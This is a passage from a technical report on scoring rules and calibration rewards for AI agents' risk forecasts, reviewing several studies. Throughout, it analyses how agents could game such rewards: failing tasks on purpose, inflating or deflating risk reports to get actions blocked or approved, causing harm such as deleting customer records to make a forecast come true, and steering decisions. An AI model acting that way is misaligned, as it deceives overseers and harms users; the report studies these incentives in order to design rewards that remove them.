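Haghtalab and colleagues call a calibration measure truthful if a forecaster who knows the true probabilities minimizes the expected error by reporting them. They also want it to be complete, meaning that the average error of accurate forecasts shrinks towards zero as forecasts accumulate, and sound, meaning that the average error of inaccurate forecasts doesn't. ECE is complete and sound but far from truthful. The Brier penalty is truthful and sound but not complete, because an honest forecaster of fair coin flips is penalized 0.25 on every flip, however many there are. Their own measure is a smoothed calibration error computed on a random subset of the forecasts. The forecaster can't know which past errors will count, so misreporting to offset them gains little. Under this measure, the expected error of honest forecasts is within a constant factor of the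 lowest achievable.

For forecasts scored together as a batch, Hartline and colleagues found an exact solution, which they call averaged two-bin calibration error. It works as follows:

1. Split the reports into two bins at a random boundary between 0 and 1.
2. In each bin, subtract the number of harms from the sum of the reports, and square the difference.
3. Add the two squares and divide by the square of the number of cases.
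4. Average the result over all possible boundaries.

The usual squared version of ECE divides each bin's squared difference by the size of the bin, so each additional bin adds chance error. For the 200 migrations, chance contributes 0.00084 if honest reports occupy two bins, but 0.00042 if the agent pools everything in one. Leaving out that division makes the measure truthful. Chance then contributes 0.00042 however the reports fall into bins, because the variances of independent outcomes add up to the same total (own calculation). The rest of the expected error depends on the reports and is zero when they are honest.

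Agent A can still tie with an honest agent on this measure. In a batch of exactly 100 small and 100 large migrations, its overestimates and underestimates cancel, so both agents score 0.00042. Hartline and colleagues prove that no other policy does as well as honesty when the batch is a random sample of cases. The mix of small and large migrations then varies, which raises Agent A's expected error to 0.00045. The reversed reports, which had a perfect average gap, score about 0.0025 in the fixed batch (own calculation).

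Lu and colleagues extend the method to predictions with more than two possible outcomes. They compared versions of an image classifier using 5 bins and then 2,000. Changing the number of bins reversed the relation between the usual calibration error and predictive quality, but the ranking stayed much more stable under the truthful errors.

*Truthful Calibration Measures for Sequential Prediction* (Gokul, Hartline and colleagues, 2026) proves that when an agent sees each outcome before its next report, no measure can be exactly truthful, complete and sound, even if the outcomes are independent. The paper's example is a run of fair coin flips followed by equally many events that are certain to happen. In the rare case that every flip comes up 0, an honest forecaster has said 0.5 for a long run of zeros, which looks badly miscalibrated. If the forecaster keeps saying 0.5 for the certain events,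 the record looks perfect, because half of all the events happened. Any complete and sound measure that ignores the order of events must give the dishonest record a better score when the sequence is long enough. The full proof also covers measures that depend on order, by changing one entry of the record at a time until a lie improves the score.

This result matters more in principle than in practice, because the gain that the proof guarantees from lying is exponentially small, since the rare sequence has to occur first. For 20 forecasts, the gain is about one five-millionth of the difference between the measure's scores for calibrated and miscalibrated records (own calculation from the proof's bound). Gokul and colleagues also construct measures that are very nearly truthful. These measures start with an ordinary calibration error, subtract an allowance for chance, set negative results to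 zero, and add a lightly weighted Brier penalty.

Truthfulness is harder to achieve when a measure must also protect the people who act on the forecasts. Kleinberg and colleagues' U-calibration, for example, measures the worst regret that any such user could suffer. Qiao and Zhao (2025) show in *Truthfulness of Decision-Theoretic Calibration Measures* that U-calibration can reward forecasters for exaggerating their uncertainty. They prove that no complete measure that limits everyone's regret can be truthful for all sequences of events. This conflict largely disappears if the true probabilities contain a little random noise, and they offer a measure that is nearly truthful in that case.

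Training an agent requires none of these constructions. Completeness matters to someone who wants a score of zero to mean "well calibrated". A reward only has to make honest reports score better than dishonest ones. The average Brier penalty over a batch does this exactly, whether or not the agent sees outcomes along the way, provided its reports don't affect those outcomes.

### Comparing a report with the group's results

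GRPO offers another way to get a frequency, because it makes several attempts at the same task. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (Ma, Wen and colleagues, 2026) uses these attempts, in groups of eight, to train language models to state their confidence after answering mathematics and programming questions. One version of the method, DCPO-G, penalizes the absolute gap between the stated confidence and the share of the group's answers that were correct. The main version, DCPO, uses a target that averages this share with 1 if the answer itself was correct, or 0 if it was not.

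An absolute gap rewards reporting the median of the target. If each of eight attempts has a 5% risk of failure, there is a 66% chance that none fails, so the median failure rate is 0 and so is the best report. With 16 attempts, the chance of no failures drops to 44%. The median is then one failure in 16, and the best report is 0.0625. The table gives the best risk report for an agent that assigns the same independent risk to every attempt (own calculation):

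| Attempts in group | DCPO-G, risk 5% | DCPO-G, risk 10% | DCPO, risk 5% | DCPO, risk 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0 | 0.125 | 0 | 0.063 |
| 16 | 0.063 | 0.063 | 0.031 | 0.063 |
| 32 | 0.031 | 0.094 | 0.016 | 0.047 |
| Very many | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.025 | 0.05 |

When the target is the group frequency, the agent's best report approaches the true risk as the group grows, though not steadily. With the mixed target, it never does. For risks below one half, the best report tends to half the true risk, because the agent's own attempt usually succeeds and adds nothing to the target. An agent with a 90% chance of being right therefore does best to claim about 95% confidence, a mild form of the overconfidence that Ma and colleagues set out to correct.

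The paper proves that the average confidence should match the true success rate, but the proof assumes a strictly proper scoring rule, and the absolute gap isn't one. The paper also argues, correctly, that the group's share of successes is a less noisy target, but its calculation treats that share as equal to the real chance of success, which requires a very large group. Squaring the gap would make the honest report best for any group size and either target, as long as every attempt has the same risk (own derivation).

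But attempts at the same task often differ, and a group frequency describes the task more than any single attempt. Under DCPO-G, an agent that knows it has made a mistake gains little by lowering its confidence, because its own answer counts for only an eighth of the target. The results for an 8-billion-parameter model fit this explanation. The table gives averages over five mathematics benchmarks, except for AUROC, which comes from AIME 2025, a hard competition.

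| Target | ECE | Accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group's share only (DCPO-G) | 0.209 | 60.5% | 0.836 |
| Own answer only | 0.138 | 58.7% | 0.723 |
| Mixture (DCPO) | 0.128 | 60.8% | 0.951 |

The low ECE in the second row doesn't show that the single-outcome absolute gap is safe. A model that claimed only 0% or 100% confidence and was right 86% of the time would have an ECE of 0.14 (own calculation). A model that Ma and colleagues trained with a Brier term in its reward had an ECE of 0.139, only slightly worse than DCPO's, but its accuracy was lower, at 56.5%. They attribute DCPO's advantage to its separate rewards for the answer and the confidence statement. When they removed this separation, accuracy fell to 57.3% and ECE rose to 0.258. A developer could keep the separate rewards and replace the absolute gap with a squared one.

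### Matching rates and ranking cases

Yao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Utilizing and Calibrating Hindsight Process Rewards via Reinforcement with Mutual Information Self-Evaluation*, match rates in a looser way. Their agents play text games and shop online. After each attempt, the model labels each of its own actions as useful or not, and the labels become rewards. A model could profit by praising everything it did, so a further reward compares the share of actions it called useful with the share of the maximum score it achieved:

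reward = 2 × clip(1.2 − 2 × gap, 0, 1) − 1,

where "clip" limits the value to between 0 and 1. The reward is 1 for any gap up to 0.1, falls in a straight line, and stays at −1 from a gap of 0.6. Yao and colleagues chose the shape by judgement and deliberately tolerate small gaps.

These labels come after the attempt, but a developer might apply the same formula to warnings that an agent gives beforehand. The formula would then compare the share of actions the agent flags with the share that cause harm. If no more than 10% of actions cause harm, an agent that never flags anything would get the full reward. If harm is more common, only the number of flags matters, so random flags would earn the same reward as the same number of accurate ones (own derivation).

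The rate-matching reward still helped in the experiments. Yao and colleagues labelled 764 actions by hand in a cooking game. An 8-billion-parameter model trained with the reward agreed with 72.3% of their labels, compared with 65.9% when trained without it. Adding the reward also raised the success rate on new games from 25.6% to 28.9%, and reduced the share of actions the model wasted on checking what it was carrying from 24.3% to 14.3%. A crude limit on self-praise can evidently be useful when the labels themselves earn rewards, even though it doesn't directly reward the model for labelling the right actions.

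Other methods reward only the order of the reports, not their level. Wang, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration-Aware Policy Optimization for Reasoning LLMs*, pair correct and wrong answers to the same question and penalize the model for being less sure of the correct one. They calculate the model's confidence from the probabilities of the words in its answer instead of having the model state it. These probabilities can't be read directly as a chance of being right, so they aim only for a good ranking. Their method, CAPO, improved the ranking by up to 15% for a 1.5-billion-parameter model, with accuracy similar to or better than GRPO's.

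Under the same approach, an agent could raise or lower all its risk reports together without changing its expected penalty. Suppose a developer applies CAPO's type of penalty, ln(1 + e^(−d)), to pairs of migrations in which exactly one caused harm, where d is the harmful migration's reported log-odds minus the harmless one's. The agent minimizes its expected penalty by reporting the correct ratio between the two migrations' odds. For risks of 2% and 18%, that ratio is 10.8, but reports of 15% and 66% have the same ratio and so the same expected penalty. A gate that blocks migrations with a reported risk above 20% would let both run on the honest reports but block the riskier one on the inflated reports. Adding a Brier penalty would discourage this inflation without distorting the ratio, because honest reports minimize both expected penalties (own derivation).

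### Correcting the estimate in code

Instead of rewarding the agent, a developer can let code keep a running estimate of the risk for each kind of action. After every outcome, the code moves the estimate a fraction s of the way towards it:

new estimate = old estimate + s × (Y − old estimate).

Suppose the estimate for a kind of migration starts at 0.30, the true frequency of harm is 10%, and s is 0.1. The estimate averages 0.124 after 20 migrations and 0.101 after 50. It keeps fluctuating because each harm raises it sharply and each harmless migration lowers it slightly. Its standard deviation is about 0.07, which is large for a risk of 0.10. Setting s to 0.01 reduces this to 0.02, but the estimate then adapts about ten times more slowly. If the frequency of harm doesn't change, the code can use s = 1/n for the nth outcome, which gives the ordinary running average (own calculation).

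This rule uses the signed gap to move the estimate up after harm and down otherwise. These movements balance only when the average gap is zero, which happens when the estimate equals the true frequency. The signed gap is useless as a penalty, but it works here because the rule doesn't minimize it. The signed gap also equals minus half the slope of the Brier penalty, so each update is a small step of gradient descent on that penalty (own derivation).

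Other update rules have the same faults as other penalties. A developer might raise the estimate by 0.01 after harm and lower it by 0.01 after no harm. Harmless outcomes are more common for any risk below one half, so the estimate drifts to 0, as a report does under the absolute gap. Changing the step sizes only changes the risk at which the drift reverses.

Unequal fractions are easier to add by accident. "Lose trust quickly and regain it slowly" sounds sensible, and a developer could implement it with s = 0.3 after harm and s = 0.1 after no harm. At the balance point, the expected upward and downward movements are equal:

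p × 0.3 × (1 − estimate) = (1 − p) × 0.1 × estimate.

The estimated odds are therefore three times the true odds, so the estimate for a 10% risk settles around 0.25. A squared gap with a weight of 3 on harm produces the same bias (own derivation). Using the same fraction in both directions removes the bias.

Code can also estimate the agent's average error and subtract it from later reports, but a single correction can fix only the average. Agent B reports 0.20 for small migrations and 0.50 for large ones, an average of 0.35 when the true average is 0.10. Subtracting 0.25 gives −0.05 for the small ones, which is impossible, and 0.25 for the large ones, whose true risk is 0.18 (own calculation). Separate corrections for small and large migrations would fix both, but each would be estimated from fewer outcomes.

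### Learning from a memory of past outcomes

A memory file leaves the correction to the model, so no update rule determines how far its next report moves.

The trading agents in *Representation Signatures and Risk-Feedback Alignment in LLM Trading Agents* improved their "calibration" this way, but the word has an unusual meaning there. The agent proposes a portfolio, and a risk layer reduces any positions that break its limits. The calibration gap is the total size of those changes, and the score is

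1 − min(1, gap / max(1, intended exposure)),

where intended exposure is the total size of the positions proposed. The score therefore measures agreement with the risk layer's rules. Market outcomes don't enter it, and an agent that proposes no investments at all scores a perfect 1 (own derivation).

The experiment's control conditions help separate the effect of memory from changes in the market. Five models each made 52 weekly decisions about a US stock index, Bitcoin and Ether. They received true reports of the risk layer's past interventions in one condition, a placebo with invented values in another, and no reports in a third. With true reports, every model's score rose by 0.05 to 0.16 between the first and last quarters of the run. Late in the run, the calibration gap averaged 0.47 with true reports, 0.53 with the placebo and 0.57 with no reports (averages calculated for this report).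 However, Kimi K2.5 had a slightly larger gap with true reports than without them.

Much of the change over time would probably have happened without the reports. Intended exposure fell by an average of 0.48 with true reports and 0.44 with none (own calculation), so the models became more cautious even when they had no record of the risk layer's interventions. With one run per model and condition, the evidence supports a modest benefit from accurate feedback.

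In a further test, three models' memories contained reports of severe violations that hadn't happened. All three models reduced their late exposure, by between 0.035 and 0.135, and two also earned lower returns than with true reports. A developer who writes a biased regret signal into an agent's memory therefore can't rely on the agent to notice the bias.

*Critic Experience Bank* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) stores something closer to a record of risks and outcomes. Before each action, a separate language model, the critic, estimates how likely the action is to advance the task. When the attempt ends, a language model labels each action as productive or unproductive. The bank stores this label with the critic's estimate, the context, the action and its observed result. Before a new action, the system retrieves related productive and unproductive examples and shows them to the critic,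 whose weights never change.

Zeng and colleagues tested the bank with three critic models on four benchmarks covering web browsing, mobile apps and command-line tasks. The bank had the best or joint best ECE, Brier score and AUROC in all twelve combinations, and it reduced ECE by up to 53.8% compared with the strongest training-free alternative. They measured these results against labels from fixed rules, so the improvement wasn't just closer agreement with the model that wrote the memory. In use, though, the bank depends on that model's labels, and such labels can be badly skewed. For example, the untrained model in Yao and colleagues' cooking game judged 81% of its inventory checks to be useful.

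The choice of examples can mislead an agent even if every label is correct. A memory that contains only failures, or equal numbers of harmful and harmless cases, hides how rare harm is, much as class-balanced training data does. If 3 of the last 100 similar migrations caused harm, the memory should include that count alongside any examples.

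## When the agent controls the outcome or the gate hides it

A proper scoring rule rewards honesty only if the agent can't affect the outcome and someone records the outcome whatever the agent reports. In practice, both conditions may fail. An agent that runs a migration also decides how carefully to run it, and a gate that blocks the migration leaves no outcome to score.

When p is fixed and the developer scores every action, the p(1 − p) part of the expected Brier penalty does not affect which report is best. But an agent that can change p or avoid being scored can shrink that part, sometimes by misreporting and sometimes by doing worse work.

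### Failing on purpose

Suppose an agent has a 70% chance of completing a task. Under the Brier penalty alone, its expected penalty is 0.21 if it tries its best and reports its risk honestly. If it instead writes nonsense and reports a 100% risk of failure, its penalty is 0, because the report is perfectly accurate even though the work is worthless.

The obvious repair is to reward success as well. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, call their version RLCR, for reinforcement learning with calibration rewards. The model answers a question, states its confidence c, and earns

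s − (c − s)²,

where s is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. This is the reward that Xuan and colleagues started from. If the model's chance of being right is q and it reports honestly, it expects

q − q(1 − q) = q².

The 70% agent's expected reward is now 0.49 for an honest attempt and 0 for deliberate failure. Because q² rises with q, a better chance of success always increases the expected reward.

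The bonus has to be large enough to remove the incentive to fail deliberately. With a bonus of k for success, the honest agent expects kq − q(1 − q), which is negative whenever its risk of failure, 1 − q, is greater than k. A bonus of 0.5 makes deliberate failure worthwhile for every task the agent expects to fail more than half the time, while a bonus of 1 is enough for all tasks (own derivation). Damani and colleagues prove that a large enough bonus exists for any bounded proper rule. None exists for the log penalty, because the penalty for an unlikely success can be arbitrarily large.

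RLCR lowered accuracy only slightly in their experiments with a 7-billion-parameter model. On questions from which they had removed some of the relevant paragraphs, the RLCR model answered 62.1% correctly with an ECE of 0.03, while a model rewarded only for correctness answered 63.0% correctly with an ECE of 0.37. On mathematics, accuracy was 72.7% against 72.9%, and ECE was 0.10 against 0.26. The improvement in ECE came mostly from the reward. Prompting the correctness-only model to analyse its uncertainty lowered its ECE on the first task only to 0.34, while the RLCR model's ECE was 0.09 even without that analysis.

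A separate forecaster avoids the problem because it can't make the other model fail. Damani and colleagues also trained a second model to predict whether the correctness-only model's answers were right. Its ECE was 0.07 on the first task and 0.10 on mathematics, nearly as good as RLCR's, but this approach requires training and running two large models.

### When the forecast is about harm

RLCR works because the agent forecasts the same event that earns the bonus. Suppose instead that the agent gets 1 point for completing a migration and loses points equal to the Brier penalty on its forecast of harm, with no gate. If it works carefully and reports its 10% risk of harm, its expected score is 0.91. If it completes the migration, deletes the customer records and reports a 100% risk, its score is 1.

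The developer therefore has to charge the agent for the harm itself. With a charge of C, the agent gains by making harm certain whenever it believes the risk is above C, so a charge of 1 is again enough for every risk. This charge also removes the incentive to cause harm after reporting. An agent that has reported a 70% risk receives a penalty of 0.49 if no harm follows and only 0.09 if it does, so without the charge it would prefer the harm (own derivation). *Information Elicitation for Decision Making* (Chen and Kash, 2011) mentions a human equivalent studied by Shi, Conitzer and Guo, in which employees bet on when a product will launch and can delay it.

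Even then, the Brier penalty makes the agent more cautious than the harm charge alone would. A 10% risk lowers its expected reward by 0.10 through the harm charge and by another 0.09 through the Brier penalty on an uncertain outcome, so it would refuse a migration if the reward for completing it were less than 0.19. This extra caution becomes small if the developer sets the harm charge much higher than the largest Brier penalty and scales the completion reward to match (own calculation).

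### Conditions for a reward that cannot be hacked

Tan and colleagues call a reward "non-hackable" if it meets three conditions:

1. **Interpretability.** The reward for a right answer rises with the stated confidence, and the reward for a wrong answer falls.
2. **Proper scoring.** The best confidence to state is the true chance of being right.
3. **Best effort.** The expected reward of an honest model rises with its chance of being right.

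The third condition is easy to check. As an honest model's chance of success rises, its expected reward changes at a rate equal to the reward for being right minus the reward for being wrong, both at its current confidence. The first condition makes that difference smallest at a confidence of 0. So if a formula meets the slope condition with a weight that is never negative, a developer only has to check that, at a confidence of 0, a right answer is rewarded at least as much as a wrong one. The Brier penalty alone fails this check because it gives a right answer −1 and a wrong answer 0. RLCR, which Tan and colleagues call Brier-1, just passes because it gives both 0.

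They compared this reward with two that fail. Brier-2 doubles the Brier penalty but keeps the bonus at 1, so giving up earns more reward than trying when the chance of success is below 50%. Log-1 adds a bonus of 1 to the log reward, and giving up earns more below about 65%. The table shows the accuracy of a 3-billion-parameter model after training on each dataset. In HotpotQA-Modified, the hard questions are missing more of the sources needed to answer them.

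| Reward | BigMath, hard | DeepMath, easy | HotpotQA-Modified, easy | HotpotQA-Modified, hard | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 32.3% | 53.1% | 62.7% | 21.0% | 65.7% |
| Brier alone | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Log-1 | 27.5% | 0.0% | 20.2% | 2.0% | 64.7% |
| Brier-2 | 31.9% | 0.0% | 53.0% | 9.6% | 65.1% |
| Brier-1 | 31.2% | 51.1% | 63.2% | 20.3% | 65.0% |

Under the Brier penalty alone, the model gave up on everything, including easy BigMath problems it could have learned to answer correctly 95% of the time. Some models trained on hackable rewards wrote "Unknown" with a confidence of 0. On HotpotQA-Modified, the losses closely follow the theory. With Brier-2, the model lost about a sixth of its accuracy on easy questions and more than half on hard ones, and with Log-1 it lost more on both. This selective failure is hard to notice because the model still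 does most of the easy work.

The theory doesn't predict when a model will discover the loophole. Brier-2 destroyed accuracy on DeepMath but did almost no damage on hard BigMath problems, even though the model answered only a third of those correctly.

A non-hackable reward also doesn't guarantee good work. The Brier-log hybrid meets all three conditions, but accuracy with it was only 33.1% on easy DeepMath problems, possibly because it rewards improvement weakly. For a model with a 40% chance of success, each extra percentage point raises the expected reward by 0.010 under the correctness-only reward, 0.008 under Brier-1 and 0.005 under the hybrid (own calculation). Raising the bonus for success, as the margin in Xuan and colleagues' MSCR does, strengthens the incentive to improve without affecting honesty.

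A bigger bonus and clipping can fix the log reward. Tan and colleagues also tested a version whose bonus is ln 202, or about 5.3 times the weight on the log term. With that bonus, raising the chance of success increases the expected reward whenever that chance is above 1/203. Clipping confidence at 1/203 ensures that improvement below that point doesn't lower the expected reward. Even without clipping, accuracy stayed close to that of the correctness-only model on every dataset.

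### Blocked actions have no outcome

Suppose a gate blocks every action with a reported risk of 0.20 or more, and the developer applies the Brier penalty only to actions that run. If the agent believes its migration has a 10% risk and reports that honestly, it expects a penalty of 0.09. If it reports 0.20, the gate blocks the migration and the penalty is 0. Overreporting avoids the penalty in the same way for every risk between 0 and 0.20, so an agent that minimised only this penalty would report at least 0.20 for all of them.

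A reward for finishing the job can reverse the bias. If the agent also earns 1 point per completed migration, it gets nothing for honestly reporting a 30% risk, because the gate blocks the migration. If it reports just under 0.20, the migration is approved and its expected score is 1 − 0.22 = 0.78 (own calculation). Not scoring blocked migrations can therefore lead the agent to overstate or understate risk, depending on what else it earns.

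A developer might charge a fixed amount K for every blocked action. Let t be the gate's threshold. For a risk below t, the agent pays p(1 − p) if it is honest and K if it inflates its report past the gate. For a risk above t, it pays K if it is honest, and about (p − t)² + p(1 − p) if it reports just under t to get through. At p = t, running the action costs t(1 − t) either way. Setting

K = t(1 − t)

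therefore makes the honest side of the gate the cheaper one for every belief, provided t is no more than one half. For a gate at 0.20, the right charge is 0.16. The table compares this with other ways of handling blocked actions when the agent has no other reward (own derivations):

| Treatment of blocked actions | Best report at p = 0.10 | Beliefs that the agent misreports |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 0.20 or more | Inflates everything between 0 and 0.20 |
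| Fixed charge of 0.05 | 0.20 or more | Inflates those from 0.053 to 0.20 |
| Fixed charge of 0.16 | 0.10 | None across the gate |
| Fixed charge of 0.25 | 0.10 | Deflates those from 0.20 to 0.35 to just under 0.20 |
| Count as safe (Y = 0) | 0.20 | Reports 0.20 for everything above 0.042 |
| Count as harmful (Y = 1) | 1 | Reports 1 for everything above 0 |

If blocked actions count as safe because no harm occurred, a blocked report of 0.20 incurs a penalty of only 0.04. That is less than the expected penalty for running any action with a risk above 4.2%, so the agent would report 0.20 whether the risk was 5% or 95%.

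Even the right fixed charge gives the agent no reason to distinguish between risks above the gate, so a person reviewing a blocked migration can't learn much from the reported risk. Chen and Kash call such a rule quasi-strictly proper, meaning the agent has to be honest about any action that might run but loses nothing by misreporting the others.

The charge also has to offset any reward for completion. If a completed migration earns 1 point, a blocked one has to earn 0.84, which is 1 minus the charge of 0.16 (own derivation). *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (2011) develops scoring rules for experts who care which decision is made. These rules compensate the expert for decisions it likes less, as Chen, Kash and colleagues (2014) explain in *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making*. In the 2011 model, however, the event being forecast doesn't depend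 on the decision.

### Auditing a random share of blocked actions

A better repair is to find out what some of the blocked actions would have done. Suppose that after each blocked report, a program draws a random number and, with a 5% chance, runs the action in a sandbox, such as a copy of the database. It charges the audited actions 20 times the Brier penalty and the other blocked actions nothing. The expected penalty is then

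0.05 × 20 × Brier penalty = Brier penalty,

so the agent faces the same incentive as if the developer had scored every action. Honesty is once again the only best policy, both above and below the gate.

Chen and colleagues prove the general result that if every option has some chance of being tried, dividing a strictly proper score by the chance of trying the option keeps it strictly proper. If some option has no chance, no scoring rule can achieve their form of strict properness, because nothing depends on what the expert says about that option. They compare the method to a teaching assistant who has time to grade only one question per exam. Students will study equally for every question if any question might be graded and the assistant divides its mark by the chance of choosing it.

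Without the weight, the problem returns. If audited actions got only the ordinary Brier penalty, an agent that believed the risk was 10% would expect a penalty of 0.005 for reporting 0.20, instead of 0.09 for reporting honestly. Capping the penalty has a similar effect. With 5% audits and a cap of 1, the average penalty for a blocked action can never exceed 0.05 (own calculation).

The developer also has to know the chance of an audit. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) points out that the method otherwise needs an unbiased estimate of the weight, and that it is unclear whether one exists. Blocked actions that a person later approves are therefore a poor substitute for random audits, because people tend to approve the ones that look safe and nobody knows how likely each approval was.

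The sandbox must also show the same harms as the real system. Suppose it reveals only half of them, for example because nobody uses the copy and so nobody notices missing records. An agent that believes the risk is 10% then does best to report 0.20, because a blocked action will look safer than one that runs. An agent that believes the risk is 30% also does best to report 0.20, because the sandbox will show harm only 15% of the time (own calculation). If the agent carries out the sandbox run, the penalty for harm must apply there too. Otherwise, the agent could cause harm in the sandbox to make a high forecast come true without a penalty.

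In theory the developer can make the audited share as small as they like, but small shares make the penalties very noisy. The table shows this effect for an agent that honestly reports a 30% risk (own calculation). The last column compares how many blocked actions it takes to measure the average penalty with the same precision.

| Share audited | Penalty if an audit finds harm | Standard deviation | Blocked actions needed |
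|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.49 | 0.18 | 1 |
| 20% | 2.45 | 0.59 | 10 times as many |
| 5% | 9.8 | 1.23 | 45 times as many |
| 1% | 49 | 2.78 | 230 times as many |

Combining audits with the fixed charge reduces the noise. At a 5% audit rate, the program charges 0.16 for every blocked action and, after an audit, adds 20 times the difference between the Brier penalty and 0.16. The expected penalty still equals the Brier penalty, but the developer needs about 21 times as many blocked actions instead of 45 times as many (own derivation).

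Some actions have no realistic sandbox. An email to a customer, for instance, has its effect only when somebody reads it. Running a few such actions at random would satisfy the theory but defeat the purpose of the gate. *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (2023) raises the same objection to randomised decisions and suggests scoring forecasts of an observable proxy for the consequences. An agent might forecast whether a reviewer who reads every draft would object to the email. The developer can score that forecast whether or not the email is sent, but an honest answer is then only as useful as the reviewer's judgement.

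### Forecasts that steer a choice

Agents often forecast several options so that a person or program can choose the best. Othman and Sandholm showed in 2010 that ordinary proper scoring rules can fail here. In an example that Boeken and colleagues adapt from theirs, one option has a 50% chance of success, the other has a 25% chance, and the decision-maker takes whichever has the higher forecast. If the forecaster is honest, the decision-maker takes the first option and the expected Brier penalty is 0.25. If the forecaster says the first has only a 20% chance, the decision-maker takes the second and the expected penalty falls to 0.19. The forecast for the second option is accurate, and the false forecast is never tested because the first option isn't taken.

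The forecaster gains because the worse option is more predictable. But when harms are rare enough that every option's risk is below one half, the safest option is also the most predictable, so an agent scored by the Brier penalty has no reason to steer the choice away from it (own derivation). The danger is greatest for difficult tasks, where most options will probably fail.

Othman and Sandholm's solution pays 2c − c² if the chosen option succeeds and −c² if it fails, where c is the forecast chance of success. RLCR's formula pays the same amounts, since 1 − (1 − c)² equals 2c − c² (own derivation). Chen and Kash give the honest forecaster's expected score as the square of the chosen option's chance of success. So the formula that stops an agent from failing on purpose also stops it from steering a decision towards an option that is likely to fail.

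It still doesn't make the forecasts for rejected options reliable. An agent that believes two plans have an 80% and a 75% chance of success can report the second as 10% without losing anything. Othman and Sandholm proved that no rule can prevent this if the decision-maker always takes the option with the best forecast. The decision-maker would have to give every option some chance of being chosen, as with audits.

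Rewarding an agent for improving on earlier forecasts creates another loophole, which matters if one agent reviews another's forecasts. Chen and colleagues describe a company choosing between solar and wind energy. The current forecasts give solar a two-thirds chance of profit and wind two-fifths. A new expert agrees about wind but thinks solar has only a one-third chance. If the expert corrects the solar forecast, the company chooses wind, and the expert earns nothing because the wind forecast hasn't changed. If the expert also falsely claims that wind has no chance, the company chooses solar, and the expert expects to earn 2/9 for the correction. Scoring each reviewer's forecast on its own, with Othman and Sandholm's formula, removes this incentive. Chen and Kash note that paying every expert this way could be expensive, but training rewards cost nothing.

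*Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) instead has two or more forecasters compete for accuracy in a zero-sum game, where one's gain is another's loss. This gives them no incentive to influence which option the decision-maker chooses, so the decision-maker can take the best one. The paper proves that only zero-sum competition has this effect and confirms in a toy environment that models trained this way don't learn to influence the decision.

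When the developer cares about more than success, Boeken and colleagues suggest rewarding the agent mainly for how well the chosen option turns out and adding a small proper score. The score must be too small to make a worse option attractive. For example, if the expected payoffs of any two options differ by more than 0.05, the score can have a weight of 0.05. A developer often can't guarantee such a gap, especially for actions whose risk is close to break-even.

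### Reports that change the risk itself

A report can also change the risk of the action it describes. If the agent warns of danger, the operator may take a backup or watch the migration more closely. Suppose the real risk is 0.11 − 0.1r, where r is the reported risk, so each 10-point increase in the reported risk lowers the real risk by 1 point. An honest report has to be correct after people react to it, and only a report of 10% is correct in this example. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) calls such a report a fixed point.

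The Brier penalty doesn't reward it. Writing f(r) for the real risk after a report of r, the expected penalty is (r − f(r))² + f(r)(1 − f(r)), and setting its slope to zero gives

r − f(r) = −f′(r) × (0.5 − r).

The error equals the strength of the report's influence times the report's distance from one half, so it is largest for low risks. In the example, the agent's best report is 13.3%, which leaves a real risk of 9.7%. The agent exaggerates because a more careful operator makes the outcome more predictable.

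If warnings raise the risk, perhaps because a nervous operator interrupts the migration halfway, the bias reverses and favors underreporting. With a real risk of 0.09 + 0.1r for a report of r, the honest report is again 10%, but the best-scoring report is 5%, about half the real risk of 9.5%. Under the log penalty, the best-scoring report is closer to 10% in both cases, at 11.9% when warnings lower the risk and 8.0% when they raise it (own calculations).

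Oesterheld and colleagues prove that every strictly proper rule has this problem in some situations, even when there is only one honest report. For smooth rules and randomly varying influences, the best report is almost never honest, apart from reports of complete certainty. In 948 simulated cases with five possible outcomes, the distance between the best report and the resulting probabilities averaged 0.10.

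For two outcomes, some scoring rule can make the error as small as the developer wants, provided the report has limited influence on the outcome. But accuracy must then matter far more at some probabilities than at others. It might matter exponentially more near two-thirds than near one half, for example, and a model trained that way might learn little about cases near one half. For three or more outcomes, no scoring rule can make the error arbitrarily small.

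There may also be several honest reports. In another of their examples, a newspaper publishes the chance of a bank run, and readers decide whether to withdraw their money. Forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% would all prove correct. The Brier penalty is 0.09 at both 10% and 90%, so it gives the forecaster no reason to choose the 10% forecast, which makes a run unlikely, over the 90% one (own calculation).

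Changing how the agent learns can help more than changing the formula. If training treats past outcomes as fixed and only moves the report towards them, the agent gets no credit for influencing them. In the backup example, a first report of 30% produces a real risk of 8%. Reporting 8% then produces a risk of 10.2%, and reporting 10.2% produces 9.98%, so the reports settle at the honest 10% (own calculation). Oesterheld and colleagues show that several learning methods of this kind lead to honest reports under suitable conditions. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) instead constructs a simple class of scoring rules that discourages manipulation in a model that includes audits.

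Another option, which Boeken and colleagues recommend, is to ask for forecasts conditional on the response, such as the risk with a backup and the risk without one. If the report affects the outcome only through the operator's choice of response, it can't change either of these risks. But the agent may still gain by steering the operator towards the response with the more predictable outcome, and Boeken and colleagues prove that ordinary scoring rules can't prevent this in general.

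They also propose removing the cause of all these incentives by subtracting an estimate of the uncertainty from the Brier penalty. If n actions have the same risk and the same report, and a share h of them cause harm, the penalty is

(h − r)² − h(1 − h)/(n − 1).

Its expected value is exactly (r − p)², which is zero for an honest agent, however uncertain the outcome. The agent no longer gains by getting a 10%-risk migration blocked, choosing a more predictable option or failing on purpose. Those choices only score the same as honest work, so even a small reward for success is enough to stop deliberate failure (own derivation).

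The formula needs at least two outcomes for each risk, and a live migration usually happens once. A developer could run the same migration on ten separate copies of the database, but this works only if the causes of harm vary from copy to copy as they would in real use. The penalty for a single group of runs can also mislead. If two of the ten runs cause harm after an honest report of 10%, the penalty is −0.008, slightly better for the agent than the zero it expects on average (own calculation).

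## Whether models follow the incentive they are given

Theory identifies the report that scores best, but a model has to find that report through training or work it out from a prompt. In experiments, models often only partly succeed.

### Reward forms that rank cases equally well

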